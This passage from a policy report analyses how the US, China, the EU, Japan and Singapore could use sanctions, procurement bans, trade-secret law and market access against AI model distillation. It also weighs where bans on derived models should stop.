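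Financial sanctions go further. If the Treasury blocked Moonshot's property, American companies could no longer pay it, sell to it or sign contracts with it, and banks would refuse its transfers. This would affect K3 more than the same sanction on DeepSeek would affect R1, because Moonshot plans to earn money from its open weights. R1's licence requires nothing from hosts, but K3's requires large-scale commercial users to pay, and Lambda notes a clause about selling the model as a service. A large American host that needed Moonshot's agreement could not lawfully get it.

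A block on Alibaba or DeepSeek would affect Airbnb and DoorDash much less, because they have no dealings with a Chinese developer.

The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 comes closest to reaching later generations. It covers foreign persons who knowingly engaged in, or knowingly benefited from, significant theft of American trade secrets. Once officials identify such a person, the President must impose at least five of twelve listed sanctions. A foreign developer that trained on B's model, knowing how B had made it, might count as having benefited, even if it never accessed A's systems. But the Act applies only if someone stole a trade secret, and IAPS acknowledges that applying that term to a model's combined outputs would be a novel interpretation. The government first used the Act in February 2026, and IAPS wants it to consider DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax next.

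### Procurement bans

A procurement ban is simpler, because a government can decide what it buys without accusing anyone of a crime. Congress passed one in December 2025. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, reproduced by AGORA, orders the Pentagon to remove AI developed by DeepSeek from its systems. It also bars contractors from using DeepSeek's AI in their work on Pentagon contracts, but not in their other work. The Secretary of Defense can grant waivers for research, testing, essential functions, and military operations, including counterterrorism.

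The ban also covers High-Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, and any entity that High-Flyer supports or in which it owns at least 20%. The law firm Freshfields notes that this is much wider than a ban on DeepSeek alone. The law extends to "successor artificial intelligence", but only if DeepSeek or one of those entities developed it, so it does not cover what other people build from DeepSeek's models. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* covers a companion provision against using DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' systems.

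*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes two newer proposals that would reach further, to products and models built from restricted models. The China FIREWALL Act, which the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October, would stop federal agencies from buying software that relies on a restricted Chinese model. An American company could then lose its government customers because of the model inside its product. Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 names ten Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax, and also covers "derivative models", which are substantially derived from a restricted model by fine-tuning, merging, compression or distillation.

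### Cloud hosts and their customers

American cloud companies have no duty to refuse a model because it was distilled. The new rule on remote access to chips doesn't stop an American host from running K3 for an American customer. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) announces a bill that would help cloud providers flag and report suspicious customers, but like the rule, the bill targets Chinese access to chips.

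A duty on hosts could work well for the original K3, since a host can compare a customer's files with the published ones. It would work less well for a modified copy whose weights have all changed, and hardly at all for a student model trained on K3's answers.

Congress has put pressure on corporate users by questioning them. In April 2026, the two House committees wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026), the committees asked which Chinese systems the companies used, why they chose them, and what contact they had had with the developers. The committees added DoorDash to the inquiry in July. Johnson quotes them as saying that the inquiry would examine how Chinese laboratories took capabilities through "adversarial distillation" and redistributed them as open-weight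 models.

An inquiry can't forbid anything, and Bot Mutiny found no allegation that the three companies had broken a law in the parts of the report it reviewed. But an inquiry can still embarrass a company. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot, and the public learned this only after an independent developer discovered it. A company that expects Congress to ask about its base model has a reason to prefer one it is comfortable naming.

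### What the government had used by December 2026

| Tool | Whom it binds | Used over distillation? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entity List | Anyone supplying the listed company with items under American export rules | No, though a panel approved listing DeepSeek |
| Financial sanctions | Americans, and in practice most banks | No, only threatened |
| Pentagon ban on DeepSeek | The Pentagon, and contractors in their work for it | In force, but it applies whether or not DeepSeek distilled anyone |
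| Wider procurement bans | Federal agencies and their suppliers | Proposed |
| Duties on cloud hosts | Suppliers of computing power | Not over distillation |
| Congressional inquiry | Nobody, beyond having to answer questions | Yes |

The weakest tool in the table is therefore the only one that American officials had used expressly over distillation. They also came close to listing DeepSeek. In June, Stan (2026) reported in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* that the administration had held back after a panel of agencies approved the plan. Zhou found no listing over distillation by mid-October.

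The Commerce Department added seven companies in South-East Asia to the Entity List in November. One was a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026). Anthropic accuses Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign, but the stated reason for the listings was a risk that the seven companies would divert advanced chips, as Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) reports from the text of the rule.

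Washington has reasons for restraint besides fear of a quarrel with Beijing. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, suggested that the companies' own defences reduce the need for the government to step in, according to Zhou. American industry is also a powerful opponent of anything resembling a ban on open models. By 28 July, 133 organisations had signed an open letter against early restrictions on open weights, according to 张. The signatories included Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and, later, OpenAI and Google, but not Anthropic. Several of the signatories own the data centres through which a ban would have to work.

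### Where should a ban stop?

If Congress bars federal agencies from using models by the Chinese developers accused of distillation, it must also decide whether to bar models that other people have made from those models. The current law for the Pentagon does not address these derived models, while the Senate's draft would cover at least some of them.

| Model | Link to an accused developer | Ban on the developer's own models | Ban that follows weights | Ban that adds direct students | Ban on all descendants |
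| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | DeepSeek made it | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Composer 2 | Anysphere built it on Moonshot's weights | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Nemotron-3-Super | Nvidia used training data written partly by R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Olmo 3 | A Qwen model graded its answers | Not covered | Not covered | Depends on whether grading counts | Covered |
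| A start-up's model trained only on Nemotron's answers | Through Nemotron | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

A ban on the developer's own models is easy to obey, since a buyer only has to check who made the model, but it is also easy to avoid. The chairmen of the House committees complain that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. For example, an agency barred from buying K3 could buy Composer 2 instead.

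Extending the ban to direct students closes that gap, but it also covers some of the best-known American alternatives. Lambert writes in Interconnects that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are "in large part distilled" from Chinese ones and that Ai2's Olmo models have both open and closed teachers. The House chairmen want the United States to develop open models that can displace Chinese ones, but the extended ban would keep federal agencies from using two of the leading candidates.

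Whether the Senate's draft would do so depends on the word "substantially". Nvidia could argue that a few Chinese-made datasets among hundreds of sources don't make Nemotron substantially derived from anything. An official could cite Lambert's phrase "in large part" in response. A contracting officer would need a threshold, but there is no agreed way to measure how much one model contributed to another.

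Evidence would also exist mainly against companies that disclose their teacher models. People know about Nemotron's teachers because Nvidia publishes the data it uses in the later stages of training, which Lambert says hardly anyone else does. A competitor that used the same Chinese models without disclosing them would avoid the ban unless a test detected it, and the tests miss many student models. If the ban took effect, it would make sense for Nvidia to stop publishing its data.

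A ban on all descendants makes these problems much worse. Nemotron-3-Super has 465 recorded ancestors. If each had only a 1% chance of coming from a banned developer, and the chances were independent, the chance that none did would be less than 1%. The chances aren't independent, because ancestors come in families. Still, a strict ban would leave an agency with hardly any modern open models to buy, and the closed models left would be ones whose developers had merely not disclosed their ancestry.

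The ban that follows weights looks like the best option for a government worried about security. It covers Composer 2 and a copy of K3 with its refusals removed, but not Nemotron or Olmo. It is easier to enforce because models that share weights usually have measurably similar parameters. It also applies to far fewer cases, only 28 of the 1,654 dependencies that Adhikesaven and colleagues verified. Hidden flaws in a base model are also likely to remain after fine-tuning, and less likely to pass to a different base model through training data.

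This stopping point would do little for a company that wants compensation for copying, because the ban would not cover a rival that trained its own base model on K3's answers, however much of Claude's ability that model had acquired.

### Who would pay for a broad ban

Lambert doesn't expect Congress to ban open models outright. He fears vague rules that make Chinese models legally risky to build on, or paperwork that small open-source projects can't manage. Either could act as a ban on Chinese open-weight models even if Congress never voted for one. He thinks this would hurt Western academics and the smaller companies that build specialised models. He sees no immediate substitute, and thinks a new American model would need at least six months to build a real community of users. Meanwhile, researchers would move to closed platforms or to other subjects.

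DoorDash told the House committees that replacing one Chinese model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch away from most of its other uses almost immediately. This suggests that a ban would inconvenience a large company with good engineers but not seriously harm it.

Researchers have a harder time switching. A company that wants summaries of support calls can buy them from OpenAI, but a scientist who studies what happens inside a model needs its weights. The best American open-weight model also ranked only tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed. More American models are arriving, such as Beam, which the start-up Reflection AI released in October. If they catch up, a ban should do less harm, which is a reason to wait or at least to allow a long transition period.

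### Punishing fraud instead of distillation

Fedasiuk would avoid most of these drawbacks by sanctioning only laboratories that extract a competitor's outputs through fraud. Fedasiuk would treat training on the open internet, or distilling models that their developers released openly, as fair competition. The government could then sanction Moonshot, if the accusations are true, but not Nvidia or Ai2. Fedasiuk also argues that preventing everyone in the United States from distilling would protect two or three leading laboratories at the expense of every other developer.

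The test is practical because it doesn't depend on a model's ancestry. Investigators would look for false names, payments and evasion tools, which leave records. He also proposes that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, learn to verify an attack independently of the accuser.

Fedasiuk's proposal leaves K3 in circulation, which he accepts because the sanctions are meant to deter the next campaign. For the risks in models already released, he prefers disclosure, with the Federal Trade Commission requiring AI services to state which base model they use and where they process data. The House committees' "AI bill of materials", a list of the models behind a product, is a similar idea. Fedasiuk concedes that disclosure "will catch the negligent rather than the indifferent". Anysphere's customers might have kept using Composer 2 even if they had known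 about Moonshot, but disclosure would have let them, and any defence contractor that isn't allowed to use certain models, decide for themselves.

A good objection to his approach is that if sanctions never apply to the model itself, a laboratory can commit fraud, publish the resulting model, and see it spread through American companies before any sanctions listing, which Washington may be too cautious to order. Blocking the laboratory's property answers this objection only if the laboratory makes money from the model, as Moonshot increasingly does. People who run R1 at home have never made money from it.

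### A trade rule that follows goods

American law already has a rule that covers goods containing a forbidden input, however many factories the input has passed through. Under the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since June 2022, customs officers presume that forced labour went into any goods made wholly or partly in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, or by listed companies. The presumption applies to a shirt sewn in Vietnam if any of its cotton, however little, came from Xinjiang. To bring the shirt in, the importer must either show that no part of it came from Xinjiang or a listed company, or prove by clear and convincing evidence that no forced labour went into it.

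With a similar rule for distilled models, officials wouldn't have to prove the chain of distillation, because sellers would have to document where their models came from or lose the sale. The import rule has also led importers to identify suppliers they had never asked about, which is roughly what the House committees want AI companies to do.

But reversing the burden only changes who loses when the proof is missing, and the chain is no easier to prove. If an honest seller had a 0.8 chance of documenting each of five links, like the investigators in the earlier example, about two in three honest sellers would fail to document the whole chain. Large companies with lawyers and good records would do better, and university groups would do worse.

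Textile companies also have help that AI developers lack. Cotton comes with invoices and shipping papers, and laboratories can often tell from its chemistry where it grew, even after a factory has spun and dyed it. Model developers often don't know which earlier models theirs were distilled from, and there is hardly any evidence that watermark tests work beyond the first student model. Customs officers can hold cotton at a port until its papers arrive, but models don't pass through ports. Cloud hosts and government buyers could require documents before accepting a model, but this would cover only the models they host or buy.

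Cotton is also used up. A bale from Xinjiang goes into a limited number of shirts, and the next season's shirts can use cotton from Brazil. By contrast, one file of R1's answers can train any number of models. A developer who learns that the file was tainted can't remove its effects from a finished model and would have to retrain from an earlier version.

The most important difference is whether a ban takes money from the producer. A ban on shirts hurts whoever runs the cotton fields because they lose sales. Airbnb's use of Qwen earns Alibaba nothing directly, so forbidding it would hurt Airbnb more than Alibaba. The comparison fits better where the developer is paid, as Moonshot would be under a revenue-sharing deal with Microsoft, Amazon or Google. In that case, a government could take away much of the reward for distilling without tracing any descendant models.

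## What happens when governments disagree about distillation?

If ten countries have the chips and engineers to train a distilled model and nine of them forbid it, developers can train it in the tenth. They can move every training step in a chain of distilled models this way, but they can't move the teacher at the start or the customers at the end. The country that hosts the teacher can restrict access to it, and the customers' country can close its market to the finished model.

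According to DW (2026), the White House official Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot distilled Claude Fable 5 and probably trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia servers in Thailand. Moonshot denied that K3's performance came from distillation and credited original changes to the model's architecture. If Kratsios is right, the case involved an American teacher model, a Chinese developer and servers in Thailand. Moonshot could respond to a Thai ban on distillation by renting servers in another country, but it would have no other way to reach American customers if the United States closed its market to K3.

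### China's official position

China's commerce ministry responded to the American security agencies' advisory on 9 September 2026, the day after it was published. Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026) reproduces the Chinese text with a translation. The ministry called distillation a neutral technical method that developers use worldwide, including in the United States. It said the accusations had no factual or legal basis, and that China would "resolutely take countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies.

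The two governments partly agree. Chen and Li (2026) note in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, a report for the state-run Global Times, that the advisory itself describes distillation as a legitimate technique. The ministry is also right that American companies distil Chinese models, as Nvidia and Ai2 have done. But those companies used models whose developers had published the weights, while the American complaint is about false accounts, which the ministry did not mention, and evaded bans. The ministry's argument about the law is stronger, because American companies' contract, copyright and trade secret claims are all uncertain, though using false accounts could break American hacking law.

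Xinhua's English account, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), also omits an argument in the Chinese text. The ministry accused some American AI companies of abusing their advantages by writing broad geographic restrictions into their user agreements. It called these *bawang tiaokuan*, terms that a powerful company forces on its customers. On this view, a Chinese developer who evades a ban on Chinese users has only escaped an unfair term. The ministry did not discuss separate bans on training competing models, and this argument would not excuse breaking one.

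An earlier statement, from July, went further in denying the alleged facts. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the ministry cites the very short interval between American and Chinese releases as evidence against reliance on distillation. This evidence is weak because fine-tuning on a teacher model's answers can be quick.

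### When one Chinese company copies another

Chinese courts protect AI models from copying. In the best-known case, the owner of Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, sued the company behind a rival camera app, B612. Both apps had a filter that turned users into cartoon characters. The two models behind the filters had nearly the same structure and parameters, and the defendant offered no convincing evidence that it had developed its own. In 2025 the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld an award of 1.6 million yuan (about $220,000) for unfair competition. It reasoned that a model's structure and parameters are the product of investment, and that competitors may not simply take them.

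That case was about copying a model's parameters, whereas a distiller trains new ones. An older dispute over data is closer to distillation. Baidu copied large numbers of restaurant reviews from the website Dianping and displayed them in its own services. In 2017 a Shanghai court upheld damages of 3 million yuan against Baidu, even though its software had obeyed Dianping's instructions to web crawlers. Baidu lost because it used so much of the material that people no longer needed to visit Dianping. A Chinese AI company could likewise argue that a student model trained on its model's answers replaces the original. The defendant would reply that Baidu displayed the reviews themselves, while a student model generates its own answers.

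China's revised Anti-Unfair Competition Law, in force since October 2025, has made the argument easier in cases of deceit. It forbids businesses from using fraud or getting around technical controls to obtain or use data that a competitor lawfully holds, if this harms the competitor and disrupts the market. If company B in Shenzhen had used false names to collect a million answers from Alibaba's model, Alibaba would have a plausible claim. A court would still have to decide whether Alibaba "held" answers that its model generated only when B asked for them.

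American company A could bring the same claim, since the law doesn't limit it to Chinese companies. But if A, like Anthropic, doesn't sell in China, it would struggle to show that it had lost business there. It would also be asking a Chinese court to punish conduct that the commerce ministry has publicly defended.

Since August 2023, China has required companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public to use training data and base models from lawful sources. Regulators could apply this rule to a model distilled through fraudulent accounts without writing a new law. The government's refusal to treat these campaigns as wrongdoing is therefore a bigger obstacle to enforcement in China than the wording of Chinese law.

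### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026, China proposed its own export controls. The draft would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the prohibited ones include the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data.

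China's draft export controls apply to technology leaving the country, so they wouldn't restrict a Chinese company that distils an American model. They would also do little to stop an American company from distilling a Chinese one. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft excludes access through APIs, websites and apps, and exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. An American developer could therefore query a Chinese model through its API, or download K3, and train on the answers without a Chinese licence.

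A government can tolerate distillation of foreign models and still stop the resulting models from leaving the country. The exemption covers what is already public, but new open-source exports would get "simplified licensing", which suggests that publishing some new weights could require permission. AsiaOne also reports that Chinese authorities had discussed restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. If China refused permission for K3's eventual successor, company C in Ohio could not download it, however it was trained.

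The consultation closed on 15 November, and China had already begun requiring exporters to register certain transfers. The ministry's stated aims include preventing the misuse of systems that can write malicious software on their own. That aim is a reason to control what a model can do, and has little to do with which model it was distilled from.

### The EU, Japan and Singapore

Now suppose B were in Munich, Tokyo or Singapore. All three places have copyright exceptions that let companies copy protected works for data analysis, including commercial AI training. But B needs an exception only if somebody owns copyright in the teacher's answers. If nobody does, the dispute depends on contracts, trade secrets and how B got access to the teacher.

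| Question | EU | Japan | Singapore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May companies copy protected text for commercial AI training? | Yes, if access is lawful and the owner hasn't opted out | Yes, unless it unreasonably harms the owner | Yes, if access is lawful |
| Can a contract remove that permission? | Yes | Unsettled | No |
| Could false accounts make distillation unlawful? | Yes, if B obtained a trade secret | Yes, and possibly without a trade secret | Yes, and B would also lose the copyright exception |
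| Could a later developer be liable? | Yes, if it knew or should have known that someone had taken a secret | Yes, if it knew | Probably, if it knew that the information was confidential |

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive lets people discover a secret by observing, studying or testing a publicly available product. Someone who distils published weights therefore has a strong defence. An API customer has a weaker one, because a court could decide that A offers conditional access to a service, not a publicly available product. The directive also covers "infringing goods", meaning goods that benefit significantly from a stolen secret. An importer can be liable if they knew, or should have known, about the theft. This could apply to a later developer who brings a distilled model into the EU, if a court accepted that a model counts as goods and that A's answers contained a secret.

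Japan has a separate rule protecting data that businesses accumulate in large amounts and supply to selected customers behind access controls. It is unfair competition to obtain such data by fraud, or to acquire it later knowing of the fraud. A would have to persuade a court that answers generated on request count as data it had accumulated.

Singapore is the most favourable of the three to an honest distiller. Its Copyright Act of 2021 voids contract terms that exclude the data-analysis exception, so A might be unable to enforce its ban on training where the ban conflicts with the exception. But the exception requires lawful access, and the Act lists breaching a database's valid terms of use as an example of unlawful access. A customer in Singapore might therefore be free to train on A's answers but lose that freedom if it lied about its identity. This makes Singapore a riskier base for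 distillers than its copyright exception suggests, even though CNAS found much of the grey market's software running there.

### What one country can do alone

A dispute over ordinary software shows what happens when two legal systems disagree about copying. World Programming, a small British company, bought a cheap learning edition of software made by the American company SAS, under a licence that allowed only limited use. It studied how the software behaved and wrote a program that did the same job. In 2012 the EU's highest court held that copyright does not protect what a program does, and that a licence can't stop a customer from studying the program.

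In 2015, however, an American jury found that the same conduct had broken the licence and that World Programming had obtained the software by fraud. The court tripled the damages to about $79 million. The High Court in London refused to enforce the judgment in 2018, partly because a British law blocks the enforcement of foreign awards of multiplied damages. American courts still barred World Programming from selling its program to new American customers until it paid, although SAS could not stop the company from developing the copy in Britain.

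Governments can use market access in the same way, and the American government has begun to. In October 2026 it ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The order goes beyond the Pentagon's ban on DeepSeek but doesn't apply to private buyers. Bills that would reach further into agencies' software are still before Congress.

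Sanctions can also reach people who took nothing. On 19 October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) links them to Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted by a jury of stealing the company's AI secrets. One was Ding's start-up. The other four carry the Chinese name of MiraclePlus, a venture capital firm that had given the start-up seed money. The government could try to sanction an investor in a distiller in the same way, but Ding had copied confidential Google information, which is much easier to call a trade secret than a model's answers are.

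A government can also put conditions on something that a foreign developer needs. The American rule on remote access to chips could affect a data centre in Thailand because the chips are American, whatever Thai law permits. This power depends on the developer having no easy substitute, so it weakens as Chinese chips improve.

### Blocking laws and retaliation

China has laws meant to discourage compliance with foreign sanctions. Under its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021, a Chinese company can sue anyone who carries out another country's "discriminatory restrictive measures" against it. The commerce ministry used that phrase to describe the October order to federal agencies. If the Treasury blocked Moonshot's property while Microsoft was hosting K3, American law would require Microsoft to stop dealing with Moonshot, and Moonshot could then sue Microsoft in China. *What China’s New Supply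 Chain Regulations Mean to Multinational Corporations* (Yan, 2026) predicts that China's newer supply-chain rules will create more such conflicts with American or EU rules.

These laws work only against companies with customers, staff or assets in China, so an American host with none of these could ignore a Chinese judgment. Other countries' blocking laws would help Moonshot even less. The EU's blocking law covers a short list of American sanctions laws, mainly on Cuba and Iran, so a German company that dropped K3 for fear of the American government would not break it.

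Retaliation against other industries is a bigger constraint. In September 2025 the United States extended its Entity List restrictions to companies at least 50% owned by listed ones. Ten days later China announced new export controls of its own, as Cui notes in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls*. Freshfields' *China intensifies export controls over rare earths and related technologies* reports that, under these controls, some foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if controlled rare earths from China made up as little as 0.1% of their value.

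China then suspended several of its measures until 10 November 2026, according to CGTN's *Chinese commerce ministry suspends some export control measures announced on October 9* (2025). The United States suspended its affiliates rule until 9 November 2026, according to *The spokesperson of the Ministry of Commerce answers questions from reporters* (2025). H.R. 8283, the House bill on model extraction, uses the same 50% threshold for affiliates as that rule. Companies that need rare earths for motors or missiles have no stake in who distilled Claude, but a sanction over that distillation could harm them.

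China has also shown that it will match foreign lists quickly. In June 2026, it responded to Washington's expansion of a list of "Chinese military companies". The commerce ministry restricted exports to 10 American entities (MOFCOM, 2026), and China took procurement measures against 46 American companies. On 24 July, the ministry restricted 14 EU entities (MOFCOM, 2026), a day after the EU sanctioned 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong. Neither step was about distillation, but they make the September threat credible. *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the ministry threatened countermeasures again in November, this time over the rule on remote access to chips.

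### What the governments have agreed to discuss

The American government's public account of its new AI dialogue with China does not mention distillation. Trump and Xi agreed in September 2026 on a channel for warning each other about serious AI incidents. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. In its September statement, China's commerce ministry offered talks on AI's "challenges and risks" but did not ask to put distillation on the agenda.

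The omission of distillation isn't surprising. Before the talks, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, reported that Washington was willing to discuss dangers common to both countries. An AI system that escapes human control threatens both, but distillation moves capabilities from one country's companies to the other's, and the governments don't even agree that this is wrong. The talks could still make distilled models safer if officials shared ways to test them.

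The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, which binds both China and the United States, already covers part of this subject. It requires members to protect secret business information against dishonest commercial practices. This protection expressly extends to later recipients who knew, or were grossly negligent in not knowing, that someone had obtained the information through such practices. It is therefore widely accepted that people who receive a secret indirectly can have a duty to protect it. To use the agreement against distillation, the United States would first have to show that a model's answers contain a secret, which is as hard at the WTO as in an American court.

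American companies have moved faster than governments. Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have set up a joint mechanism against distillation. Allied governments have less reason to help if they lose access to the models they would be protecting. Chen and Li cite a Financial Times report that Anthropic had declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute its latest model for pre-release testing, and that some British officials feared American protectionism.

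### Can one refusing country defeat the effort?

When governments disagree, one permissive country can often undermine a ban on training distilled models, because a developer needs only one country that has enough computing power and leaves distillers alone. Suppose ten countries could host the training, and each has an independent 0.9 chance of enforcing a ban. The chance that all ten enforce it is 0.9 to the power 10, or about 35%. But if distillers can't access American models, a permissive country can't supply those models' answers.

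A developer with a finished model needs only one country that allows its release, because a single host there can serve downloads to anyone who can connect to it. Other countries can remove the model only from their own platforms.

Sale works differently, because each government decides what can be sold in its own market. If China refuses to act, the United States and the EU can still keep a model out of theirs. If the ten countries had equally large markets, and each had the same 0.9 chance of enforcing the rule, 90% of the total market would be closed on average. Each country that refused would keep only its own share open.

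Closing markets may still not deter the developer. Suppose a distilled model costs $120 million to make and could earn $200 million in China and $300 million elsewhere. If every other country refused to buy it, the developer would still make $80 million from China alone. With a home market worth only $20 million, it would lose $100 million, so one small permissive country could not sustain the business by itself. Chinese developers also have customers abroad. Chen and Li cite figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, showing that Chinese models had been used more there than American ones for 19 weeks in a row.

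| Stage | What one refusing country can preserve | What other countries still control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | A place to train, if it has enough computing power | Access to the teacher, and any foreign chips the developer needs |
| Release | Worldwide downloads | Their own hosting platforms |
| Sale | Its own market | Their own markets |

The value of an incomplete alliance depends on whether it restricts training or sales. An agreement against training that covers nine of ten countries may achieve little more than one that covers five, because developers can move to any country that stays out. An agreement against sales reduces developers' revenue further with each market that joins, so the United States and its allies could gain from one even if China never signed it.
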